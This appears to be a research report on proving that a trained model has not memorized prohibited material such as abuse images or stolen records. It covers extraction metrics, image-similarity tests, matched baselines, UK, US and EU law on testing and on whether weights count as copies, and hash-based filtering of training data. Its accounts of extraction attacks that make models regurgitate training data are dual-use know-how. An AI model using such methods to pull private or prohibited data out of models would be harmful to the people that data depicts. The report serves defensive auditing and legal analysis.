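# How to show that an AI model has not memorized prohibited material

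## What does it mean for a model to contain a copy of something?

A machine learning model has memorized a training example when its weights encode that example strongly enough that the model could reproduce it. Most of what a model learns, such as grammar, facts, and the general look of a cat, is not memorization in this sense. But some language models can recite long passages of books, and some image generators can reproduce individual photographs almost pixel for pixel, so a trained model can in a real sense contain a copy of something it was trained on. Researchers have studied memorization mostly because of privacy and copyright, but it also matters for material that a model's developer is not allowed to possess at all.

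Suppose a developer has trained a model on several billion images or documents from the web, and then learns that a few of them may have been prohibited items, meaning specific images, texts or records that the developer may not keep or reproduce. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the main example, and classified documents and stolen personal records raise the same difficulty. Something close to this happened in 2023, when researchers at Stanford found links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned web images that developers had used to train image generators. The developer can delete the data but still has the model, and would like to show that the model's weights hold no reproducible copy of the items. However, the developer can't lawfully obtain the items to test directly whether the model reproduces them.

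How bad this position is depends on what counts as a copy. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists around ten definitions of memorization. Courts have not agreed either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) notes that a German and an English court ruled in opposite ways. The technical definitions at least give something definite to measure, and the differences among them matter a good deal to anyone who wants to show that a model has not memorized something.

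### Training and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program goes through the training examples, which here are passages of text, and slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the passage. The weights stay fixed after training stops.

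A model's weights store information about its training data, in a precise technical sense, but not in a form that looks like a file. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a text file on a disk. Lemley and Cooper explain that generally nobody, including the people who built the model, can do this for a passage inside it. Researchers therefore study memorization through a model's outputs, which are evidence of memorization but don't define it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay for lawyers, describes regurgitation as a symptom of memorization in the model. This makes it harder to show that a copy is absent, because a lack of regurgitation is weaker evidence that the model has no copy than regurgitation is that it has one.

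Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "Harry" it might give most of the probability to "Potter" and a little to "Truman". To get the chance of a whole continuation y₁, y₂, … yₖ, one multiplies:

q = Pr(y₁ | prompt) × Pr(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × Pr(yₖ | prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The probability of producing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 will produce a particular 50-token passage in about three attempts out of five. At 0.9 per token, it will do so in about one attempt in 200, and at 0.5, in roughly one in a quadrillion. Memorized passages are those in which the model concentrates probability on a single next token at each step.

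A decoding procedure is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small differences caused by hardware. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens. A setting called temperature makes the distribution flatter or sharper. The model's weights are the same in every case. Whether a model can reproduce a passage is therefore defined only for a particular prompt, decoding procedure and number of attempts.

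Image generators of the usual kind, diffusion models, work differently. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe them as image denoisers and little else. In training, a program takes a clean image x, mixes in random noise ε to get

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts ε from x′. The number aₜ runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise), so training covers every level in between. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with a text prompt to steer the process if the model accepts one. There is no opening part to continue from, although the caption of a training image can play a similar role. Nor is there a string of token probabilities to multiply, so a tester who wants to know how often the model returns a given picture ordinarily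 has to generate a lot of pictures and compare.

Most people use these models through a product that filters prompts and outputs. Lemley and Cooper point out that such a product may never return a passage that the underlying model has memorized. Filters are worth having, but they don't change the weights, and the developer's problem is whether the weights contain a copy.

### Measures for text

The most common measure is discoverable extraction, where extraction means getting a model to output a memorized training example. A tester splits a training example into a prefix and a suffix, typically 50 tokens each. The tester then gives the model the prefix, decodes greedily once, and counts the example as extractable only if the output matches the suffix token for token.

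*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how that single attempt can mislead. The open model Pythia 12B gets the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. At the next position the true token ranks second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the output never returns to the true text. If the output had included the true token there, every remaining token of the suffix would have ranked first. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the model produces the complete suffix in 16.2% of attempts, so a user would get the passage after about six tries on average, even though the greedy test records it as "not extractable".

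Hayes and colleagues therefore define (n, p)-discoverable extraction: an example counts as extractable if n attempts with its prefix reproduce the rest at least once with probability p or more. If q is the chance of reproduction in one attempt, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and the condition is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

or, solved for the number of attempts, n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). For the Pythia passage, 4 attempts make success more likely than not and 17 bring it to 95%.

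A program can calculate n without running the attempts. It feeds the model the true text and reads off the probability of each successive token, so a single pass gives q, and q gives n for any chosen p. This takes little enough compute to do for thousands of passages. However, it requires the entire text of the item, including the suffix, which the developer does not have for a prohibited item.

Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values for n and p because a risk that is tolerable for stock phrases may be intolerable for personal data. That seems right, but it means the developer has to choose them. When a program samples from the whole vocabulary, q is practically never zero for any text, so "this model cannot reproduce the item" is false if taken literally. (Top-k sampling can make q exactly zero, but another user of the same weights can choose a different decoding procedure.) A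 narrower claim can be true, namely that the chance of getting the item from a specified prompt within n attempts is below p.

Some newer language models borrow the diffusion idea and fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right as ordinary models do. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to these models by letting any set of hidden positions replace the suffix. The formula stays the same, but q is harder to calculate because the tokens appear in a random order, so the tester has to average over several runs. The paper also proves, assuming that more correct context never hurts, that splitting the same recovery order into finer steps can only raise the chance of an exact reproduction. A test that used few rounds to save time would therefore understate the risk.

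All of this counts only exact matches, which is too strict for the present purpose, because a stolen medical record with one comma changed is still the record. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, found that models blocked from emitting exact strings from the training data still produce close variants, with altered punctuation, for example, or "&" for "and". They tried counting an output as memorized when its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap in wording, exceeded 0.75 against the text that actually follows in the training data. In the worst case, this doubled the number of examples counted as memorized. They chose the threshold by judging which outputs looked like copies, and they warn that it probably misses some copies and includes some outputs that are not.

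The near-verbatim version of the (n, p) measure adds a tolerance ε. It uses the probability that the output falls within edit distance ε of the true suffix (edit distance being the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other). Even for a small ε, there are far too many acceptable variants to add up their probabilities one by one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead uses a search that keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, which gives a lower bound on the total. A lower bound can show that extraction is possible, but someone who wants to deny it needs an upper bound, which this method does not give.

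### Would the model have done it anyway?

The measures so far ask whether the example comes out. Counterfactual memorization asks how much likelier it is to come out because it was in the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

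Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model does on x. The paper uses the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the true preceding text. The first term averages M over models trained with x in their data, and the second averages it over models trained without x.

To estimate this, they trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored under 0.04, because a model that has seen dozens of such notices predicts another one well whether or not it was in the training data. Very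 garbled documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

Repeated text can score low on this measure even when the model has memorized it, so a low score alone does not show that a model is free of prohibited material. Suppose a prohibited text has a duplication count of 20, meaning that it, or a near copy of it, appears 20 times in the data. Removing one copy leaves 19, so the model does just as well as before, and the score for that copy is near zero even if the model can reproduce the text perfectly. The comparison is informative here only if the models in the second group were trained on none of the copies.

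Measuring counterfactual memorization also takes far too much compute for a large model, since even one retraining is a major undertaking. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no retraining. Given the prompt "The murder was committed by", a model may well answer "John Doe" without having memorized anything, since the name is a common placeholder. The metric therefore divides the probability of a suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A large ratio means that the suffix belongs to that prefix in particular. On 50 passages, the ratio correlated reasonably well with counterfactual memorization (0.71). For the largest models tested, from the OPT and LLaMA families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that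 count as memorized under earlier definitions did not meet the new criterion.

That offers little reassurance to a developer in this position. The sequences that failed the test still met its first condition, that the model reproduces them from the prefix with high probability. The model still outputs them, even if the explanation is that they are common text. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio does not bound what a determined adversary could extract. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a still stricter notion, contextual memorization, which begins only when a model does better on a string than it could have done at any point in training without that string. A string's contextual memorization score never exceeds its counterfactual memorization score. Stricter definitions make it easier to report that a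 model has memorized little, so a developer making a negative claim needs to state which definition it uses for others to be able to judge the claim.

### Measures for images

Two image files can differ in every pixel and look the same to the eye, so an exact match is useless as a test for pictures. Nasr and colleagues use a distance. They call a training image x extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive x as an input, gets the model to produce an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. Their usual distance is

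ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the pixel values of the two images and d is how many there are. It runs from 0 for identical images to 1, and they set δ at 0.15. For a sense of scale, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. Their best-known example, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz that the image generator Stable Diffusion returned when given her name, lies 0.031 from the original.

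"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes its definition of a copy as deliberately conservative. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable picture of him, but the nearest training images are all more than 0.3 away, so the definition does not count the picture as a copy. The cutoff also misses some images that a person would call copies. A manual check of the top 1,000 candidates found 13 near-copies that had failed the numerical test.

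A fixed cutoff can also flag plain pictures that aren't copies. Nasr and colleagues tightened the threshold to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, and found that nearly all the images it flagged were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another whatever the model has memorized. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but wasn't a copy, because many other skies were just as near. Another picture was a copy even though its nearest training image was slightly farther away, at 0.07, because almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. They therefore switched to a relative distance, which divides a generated image's distance to a training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest training images.

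Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that a similarity score can't be interpreted without knowing what score a model would get if it had copied nothing. They trained or collected generators that they knew either did or did not copy, including 24 that reproduce essentially nothing. An established test for data copying flagged 10 of those 24. The test checks whether generated pictures are closer to the training images than real pictures not used in training are. Typical pictures are close to most others, so a model that produces typical pictures and avoids unusual ones will be flagged even if it copies nothing. In a toy case, the test reported strong evidence of copying by a model that had never seen the training set.

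The remedy is to pool the training images with held-out images of the same sort, shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels many times, and see whether the true labelling stands out from the shuffled ones. A model that has not memorized should not favour the particular images it was trained on over others drawn in the same way. Using a simple count of near-duplicates, this test flagged all four generators that had copied and none of the 24 that had not.

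### Completing text the model never saw

Text also needs a baseline, because a language model can reproduce a passage even if its training data contained no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens, about 150,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Then they deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

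A stricter filter, which removed any stretch of the data sharing at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, cut this to about 1%. Liu and colleagues looked up some of the passages that the model still completed after the exact filter, and all of them had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, with a word or some formatting changed. The passages it still completed after the stricter filter tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the removal experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B, and many of the texts that model completes are software licences and other boilerplate.

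In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on scrambled versions of a recent text. Random tokens replaced many of the real ones, so no version contained a long run of the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. A developer who searches the data for exact matches and finds none therefore cannot conclude that the model does not contain the item. This could happen without deliberate scrambling, since excerpts and error-ridden transcriptions alter a text in some of the same ways.

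Does this make extraction worthless as evidence? Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, think not, and reply that the supposedly unseen passages had near-duplicates in the data, so the model had in substance seen them. What a tester needs, they say, is a matched comparison: run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and count a reproduction as memorization only if it beats that baseline. If N unseen passages serve as controls, the p-value for a candidate is

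(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its cutoff date and 5,000 from after. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single supposedly unseen passage it reproduced turned out to be in the training data. An earlier check by Hayes and colleagues is consistent with this: unseen emails took orders of magnitude more attempts to reproduce than emails from the training set.

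Both groups treat extraction as completion plus membership in the training data, and they disagree largely over how loosely to define a member. If a model reproduces a long and unpredictable passage, then that passage or something very like it was in the data, but reproducing a short or formulaic one is little evidence of this. This matters for stolen personal records, which consist largely of short formulaic strings. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports that apparent recoveries of email addresses and phone numbers come mostly from cues in the prompt, and that without such cues models reproduce hardly any. For example, one can often guess a person's email address from their name and employer without using a model.

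Matched comparisons have two drawbacks for the developer in the opening example. First, they need controls of the same kind as the item under test, and a matched control for CSAM would be more CSAM. Second, the threshold limits how often a tester wrongly calls something memorized, which is the error a researcher accusing a model most wants to avoid. A developer who wants to clear a model is concerned with how often the tester misses memorized material, and the threshold doesn't limit that. Cooper and colleagues state that a score below the threshold is no evidence against memorization.

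### Three claims that people confuse

A developer who says "our model contains none of that material" could mean that the material was not in the training data, that the weights hold no reproducible copy of it, or that the model cannot produce material of that kind. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while another is false.

If the training data contained neither exact nor near copies of an item, the model had nothing to memorize, which strongly supports the claim that its weights don't contain the item. But failing to extract an item from the model is no sign that the item was missing from the data, because models retain no reproducible trace of most of their training examples.

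A claim of incapacity covers everything the model could ever output, and it is much harder to establish than the other two. Finding no copies doesn't establish it. In the Obama example, the generator produced a convincing picture of him despite having no near-identical original to reproduce. Likewise, a generator trained on no prohibited images might combine what it learned from lawful images into an unlawful one. That would be a serious failing and would require its own tests and safeguards, but it would not show that the weights hold a copy of any particular abuse image. Critics who respond to "we found no copy" with "but it can make such pictures" may well be right, but they are disputing incapacity, which is a different claim.

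The claim that a model's weights contain "no reproducible copy" of an item can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that no realistic effort would bring the item out. The stronger is that the weights contain no detectable trace of the item beyond what any similar model would predict. A model can satisfy the weaker reading and still fall far short of the stronger one. Cooper and colleagues found that for some books, a 50-token passage stands out from matched unseen text at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷. At 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractably memorized" for items that both stand out from unseen text and come out within a realistic number of attempts. For *The Da Vinci Code*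 and the model Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of the text met the first condition and 12.3% met both within 100,000 attempts.

Harm to the people in an image or a record comes from its reproduction, so the weaker reading covers most of what a developer needs to show, provided that the developer states the number of extraction attempts and allows for the possibility that extraction methods will improve. The rest of this report uses the weaker reading and treats absence from the training data as one kind of evidence for it. Such evidence can make testing the model unnecessary, but only if the search of the data would also have caught cropped, re-encoded and retyped versions.

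## What does the law let a developer hold, test and claim?

To test directly whether an image generator has memorized an abuse image, a developer has to hold the original for comparison, which is a crime, and may commit another by generating a copy. The law therefore limits what evidence a developer can gather. It also affects what the developer has to show, because courts and regulators have begun to decide when a model's weights count as a copy.

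### Testing in the United Kingdom

In England and Wales, possessing an indecent photograph of a child and making one are separate offences. Both cover "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, and the courts treat copying or downloading a file as making an image. Someone charged with possession may argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that honest research could be such a reason, though it told courts to be sceptical. There is no similar defence for making an image. The law has exceptions for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom, but none for a company checking what its model contains. A developer who tests a model for a copy of such an image and finds one has therefore probably committed the offence of making it, which is the more serious of the two.

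Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce this material. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that creating or possessing CSAM is illegal "in all contexts", so most companies have had to rely on indirect methods.

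Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so model weights can qualify. The section did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent and needs a further order to start it.

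The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, so a general image generator with a few abuse images in its training data doesn't obviously fall under it. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) supports that reading, saying that the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers". There is also a defence for people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that they had a generator of the prohibited kind. A developer who has learned of contaminated training data could find that defence harder to use, but the prosecution would still have to show that the model was such a generator.

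Sections 111 and 112 are more useful to a developer. They let the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has the defence only after regulations are made with the approval of both Houses of Parliament and that tester is then authorised. Without both the regulations and an authorisation, a developer is in the same position as before the Act.

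The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, issued by the Home Office in November 2025, explains that much is left to regulations because officials expected the conditions to be technical and to change as AI changes. The regulations may charge testers fees and create offences, punishable by a fine, for breaking their conditions. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. AISI expects only a small number of testers, working under conditions meant to stop material leaking and to protect the researchers who have to look at it.

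The defence probably covers a test for memorization. The Act defines testing as finding out whether technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of, prohibited material". That wording best fits a test of capability, but copying an image counts as making one, so the wording probably also covers a test of whether a model returns a particular image. The listed offences include possession as well as making, and the definition extends to acts done "in connection with" testing, so regulations could allow a tester to hold an original for comparison. It is less clear that they should, because a custodian (a body that may already hold such images, such as a national child protection centre) could make the comparison instead.

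The defence applies only to the listed offences. These cover abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images and some text, such as manuals on abusing children. The list does not include the offences that protect official secrets or personal data, so a developer worried about classified documents or stolen medical records could not currently use the defence. Ministers can amend the list by regulations.

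### Testing in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, and its definition includes computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from real ones. The law allows a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence helps a company that comes across one or two images while cleaning a dataset, but not one that wants to keep an image to test a model against it.

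A recent US ruling loosens the law slightly, but not for developers testing for memorization. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes *United States v. Anderegg*, in which a federal appeals court held in October 2026 that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home, but only if the images show no real person and never leave the house. A developer testing for memorization is looking for images of real children and using company equipment. Judge John Z. Lee, who wrote the ruling, invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it.

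Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a safe harbor, a law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) sets out the case. Pfefferkorn's main point is that offenders try everything to get abuse images out of a model, while the people responsible for making it safe cannot legally do the same. Companies that sincerely want safer models therefore take on legal risk by checking them. When the article appeared in September 2025, federal law gave such testers no protection. Arkansas and some other states had exempted adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

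Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract, to stop offenders from posing as safety testers. That would keep out lone impostors but do less about an employee with bad intentions, and a company would presumably still need to control who sees the outputs. Pfefferkorn also found that some people in Congress objected to protecting testers because they saw it as a favour to large technology companies that they thought deserved punishment.

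The alternatives to legislation are weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but this would be slow and leave out most developers.

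For now, a company can work through someone who may lawfully handle the material. Mithani reports that only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has federal authorisation to do so. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting CSAM, relies on authorised partners. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for the partners to tell them what went wrong. A staff engineer there said that Thorn would do more testing itself if the law were clearer. Testing through partners is slow, and a developer can't easily repeat it thousands of times.

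The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary practices for finding and removing known CSAM from training datasets. Developers who follow them would get some protection from liability. The bill would help a developer show that the material was never in the data, but it would not let the developer test a model that had already trained on it.

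Most of this debate is about what a model can produce, not what it has memorized. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about early results in which a team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another and draw a child wearing glasses. Such results are a good reason to test capability directly, but they don't show whether the model holds a copy of a training image. A safe harbor written only for capability testing might therefore not let anyone compare outputs with a known original, which is the permission a developer with contaminated data most needs.

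### Are the weights themselves a copy?

Even a developer that lawfully does no testing could break the law by holding a model's weights, if the weights count as a copy of a prohibited item. No ruling on CSAM settles whether weights count as a copy, but two copyright rulings from November 2025 show how courts approach the question.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its evidence was that ChatGPT returned the lyrics largely intact in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular training texts and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. The Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the weights held the lyrics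 in a reproducible form. The court counted this as a copy, even though the model stored the lyrics as probabilities, because EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because keeping whole lyrics goes beyond what analysing them requires. OpenAI has appealed.

GEMA also sued Suno, whose model generates songs, in the same court. GEMA again relied on outputs, this time recordings that it considered very close to famous songs.

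The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs, and also its claim about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file. Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, but argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. The judge held that weights which have never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. Getty later received permission to appeal on this point.

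The two courts applied different statutes, but the evidence before them differed even more. The Munich court could compare the lyrics with matching outputs, while the parties in London agreed that the model stored none of the pictures. Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training photographs almost exactly, as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz shows, and a claimant with such evidence would put a different question to the court than Getty did. A developer should therefore be wary of citing the Getty ruling as authority that weights never contain copies.

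US courts have not yet ruled on when a language model contains a copy of a work. Under current law, Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they don't consider this good policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but not at the time of writing.) They also note a competing view from the US Copyright Office, that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy because the weights are fixed. The Office cites no case law for this view.

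If the weights contain a copy in the legal sense, Lemley and Cooper explain, then making the model directly infringes copyright, and so does downloading it to another server, even if nobody ever asks for the work. Copyright law has ways to resolve this, because the copying may turn out to be fair use, or the parties may settle or agree a licence. An abuse image cannot be licensed. If the weights of a popular open model contain one and legally count as the image, everyone with a copy of the model has the image too.

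### What criminal law counts as an image

Copyright rulings do not bind courts applying criminal statutes, which have their own definitions. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, a photograph includes electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". US federal law similarly includes data capable of conversion into a visual image. Legislators wrote these phrases with ordinary image files in mind. A JPEG, like a model, is stored as numbers, and a program has to turn them into a picture.

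A prosecutor could argue that a model which returns an abuse photograph from a short caption is data of this kind, and that the image generator is the program that converts it. The defence could reply that a JPEG determines one picture, while a model also needs a prompt and random noise and can produce countless others from the same weights. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger when the model returns the photograph reliably, and much weaker when it does so once in a million attempts after careful searching. If courts took this view, criminal law would end up close to the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict for copyright.

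The UK Government's factsheet suggests a narrower reading. It says that offenders fine-tune models on "vast quantities of abuse imagery" and that these models "are not currently illegal", which is why ministers wanted section 72. If weights counted as photographs whenever they retained something of their training images, possessing at least some of those models would already have been an offence. But the factsheet is about models for making new images and does not address memorized images, and a government's description of the law does not bind a court.

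Liability also depends on what a developer knows. The US offence requires knowing possession, and England allows a defence to possession for a person who has not seen an image and has no cause to suspect what it is. A developer unaware of any contamination is therefore fairly safe, as is an ordinary user who downloads the weights. Once researchers report suspected CSAM in a dataset, a developer who trained on it can less easily claim that it had no cause to suspect. Testing brings the developer little legal benefit, because a positive result would turn suspicion into knowledge. The law thus gives developers some reason not to test, which is an argument for safe harbors for memorization testing as much as for capability testing.

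In a criminal case, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the weights contained an image. In the copyright cases, too, the claimant had to show that there was a copy. Neither criminal nor copyright law specifies how much evidence a developer needs before it can affirm that a model contains no copy, though European data protection law comes closer.

### How unlikely must extraction be?

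The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person) but not to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

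The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. It rejected the idea that models are always anonymous because they contain only parameters. Regulators must judge both likelihoods case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved, the technology available, and other information an attacker may have.

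An "insignificant" chance can be above zero, and the Board gave no number. It did say that context matters, so a model that anyone can download or query needs to withstand more than one that a few employees use internally, because more attempts make extraction more likely. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of returning a person's record, a single user will almost certainly never see it, but a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A developer therefore has to say how many attempts it has in mind, as with (n, p)-discoverable extraction.

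Opinion 28/2024 treats failed attacks as only one kind of evidence. Regulators should also look at how the developer chose and filtered its data sources, whether it removed or reduced personal data before training, and whether it used methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy. They should ask whether audits confirm that the developer took these steps. The tests should cover the main known attacks, including regurgitation of training data, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training examples. Regulators should also consider how widely, how often and how well the developer tested.

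The Board expects the developer to keep records of all this. They should include:

- any data protection impact assessment, and the advice of the company's data protection officer;
- the threat model, and the measures taken for each source of training data;
- evidence of the model's theoretical resistance to attack, such as the ratio of training data to parameters;
- reports stating who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

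If a regulator cannot confirm from these records that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A lack of evidence here counts against the developer, the reverse of the position in the copyright cases.

The Opinion applies directly to many prohibited items, not just by analogy, because they contain personal data. Examples are a photograph of an identifiable child and a stolen medical record. The Opinion does not cover a classified document that contains no personal data. Anonymity is also a broader claim than the developer in the opening example needs to make. A model that can reproduce one public figure's biography may not qualify as anonymous, even if it holds no trace of any prohibited item.

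In the same Opinion, the Board concluded that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made sure the model was truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier illegality should not affect that operation. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may affect later uses, and regulators can order the developer to erase the data or even the model. Under data protection law, showing that the weights retain no personal data can therefore change what a developer may do with an unlawfully trained model. It does not excuse the original collection or give immunity from criminal law.

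The requirement that the likelihood of extraction be insignificant seems reasonable for CSAM too, with a stricter threshold, because a single reproduction harms the child in the picture again. It is close to the weaker reading of "no reproducible copy", under which no realistic effort would bring the item out. The tests are harder to apply. A developer checking for an ordinary customer's address can lawfully keep the address, prompt the model and search the outputs for it. It can't run that test with an abuse image unless it has an authorisation or a custodian's help. It can still document its data sources, report how it trained the model and run attacks using lawful material, all of which the Board accepts as evidence. Each of these supports a claim about the prohibited item only with a further assumption, for example that the search of the data would have found an edited copy, or that the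 model memorizes lawful pictures about as readily as unlawful ones.

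## Can checking the training data settle the matter?

A developer can search its training data for prohibited items without anyone looking at them, because a program can compare each file with fingerprints that a custodian supplies. If the developer finds and removes every copy before training, the model has no prohibited material to memorize. For a small collection from known sources, a search can come close to showing that no copies remain. With billions of files from the web, some items will get through, and it is hard to say how many.

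### Matching against a list

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Custodians such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation hash the abuse images they have confirmed and share the hashes with companies. The companies can then recognise those images without keeping copies for comparison.

For all practical purposes, two files have the same cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, only if they are identical, so a match leaves almost no doubt. But changing one pixel, or saving the picture at a slightly lower quality, produces a completely different hash. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, as do the programs that prepare images for training. A developer who computes cryptographic hashes only after this preparation will find almost no matches.

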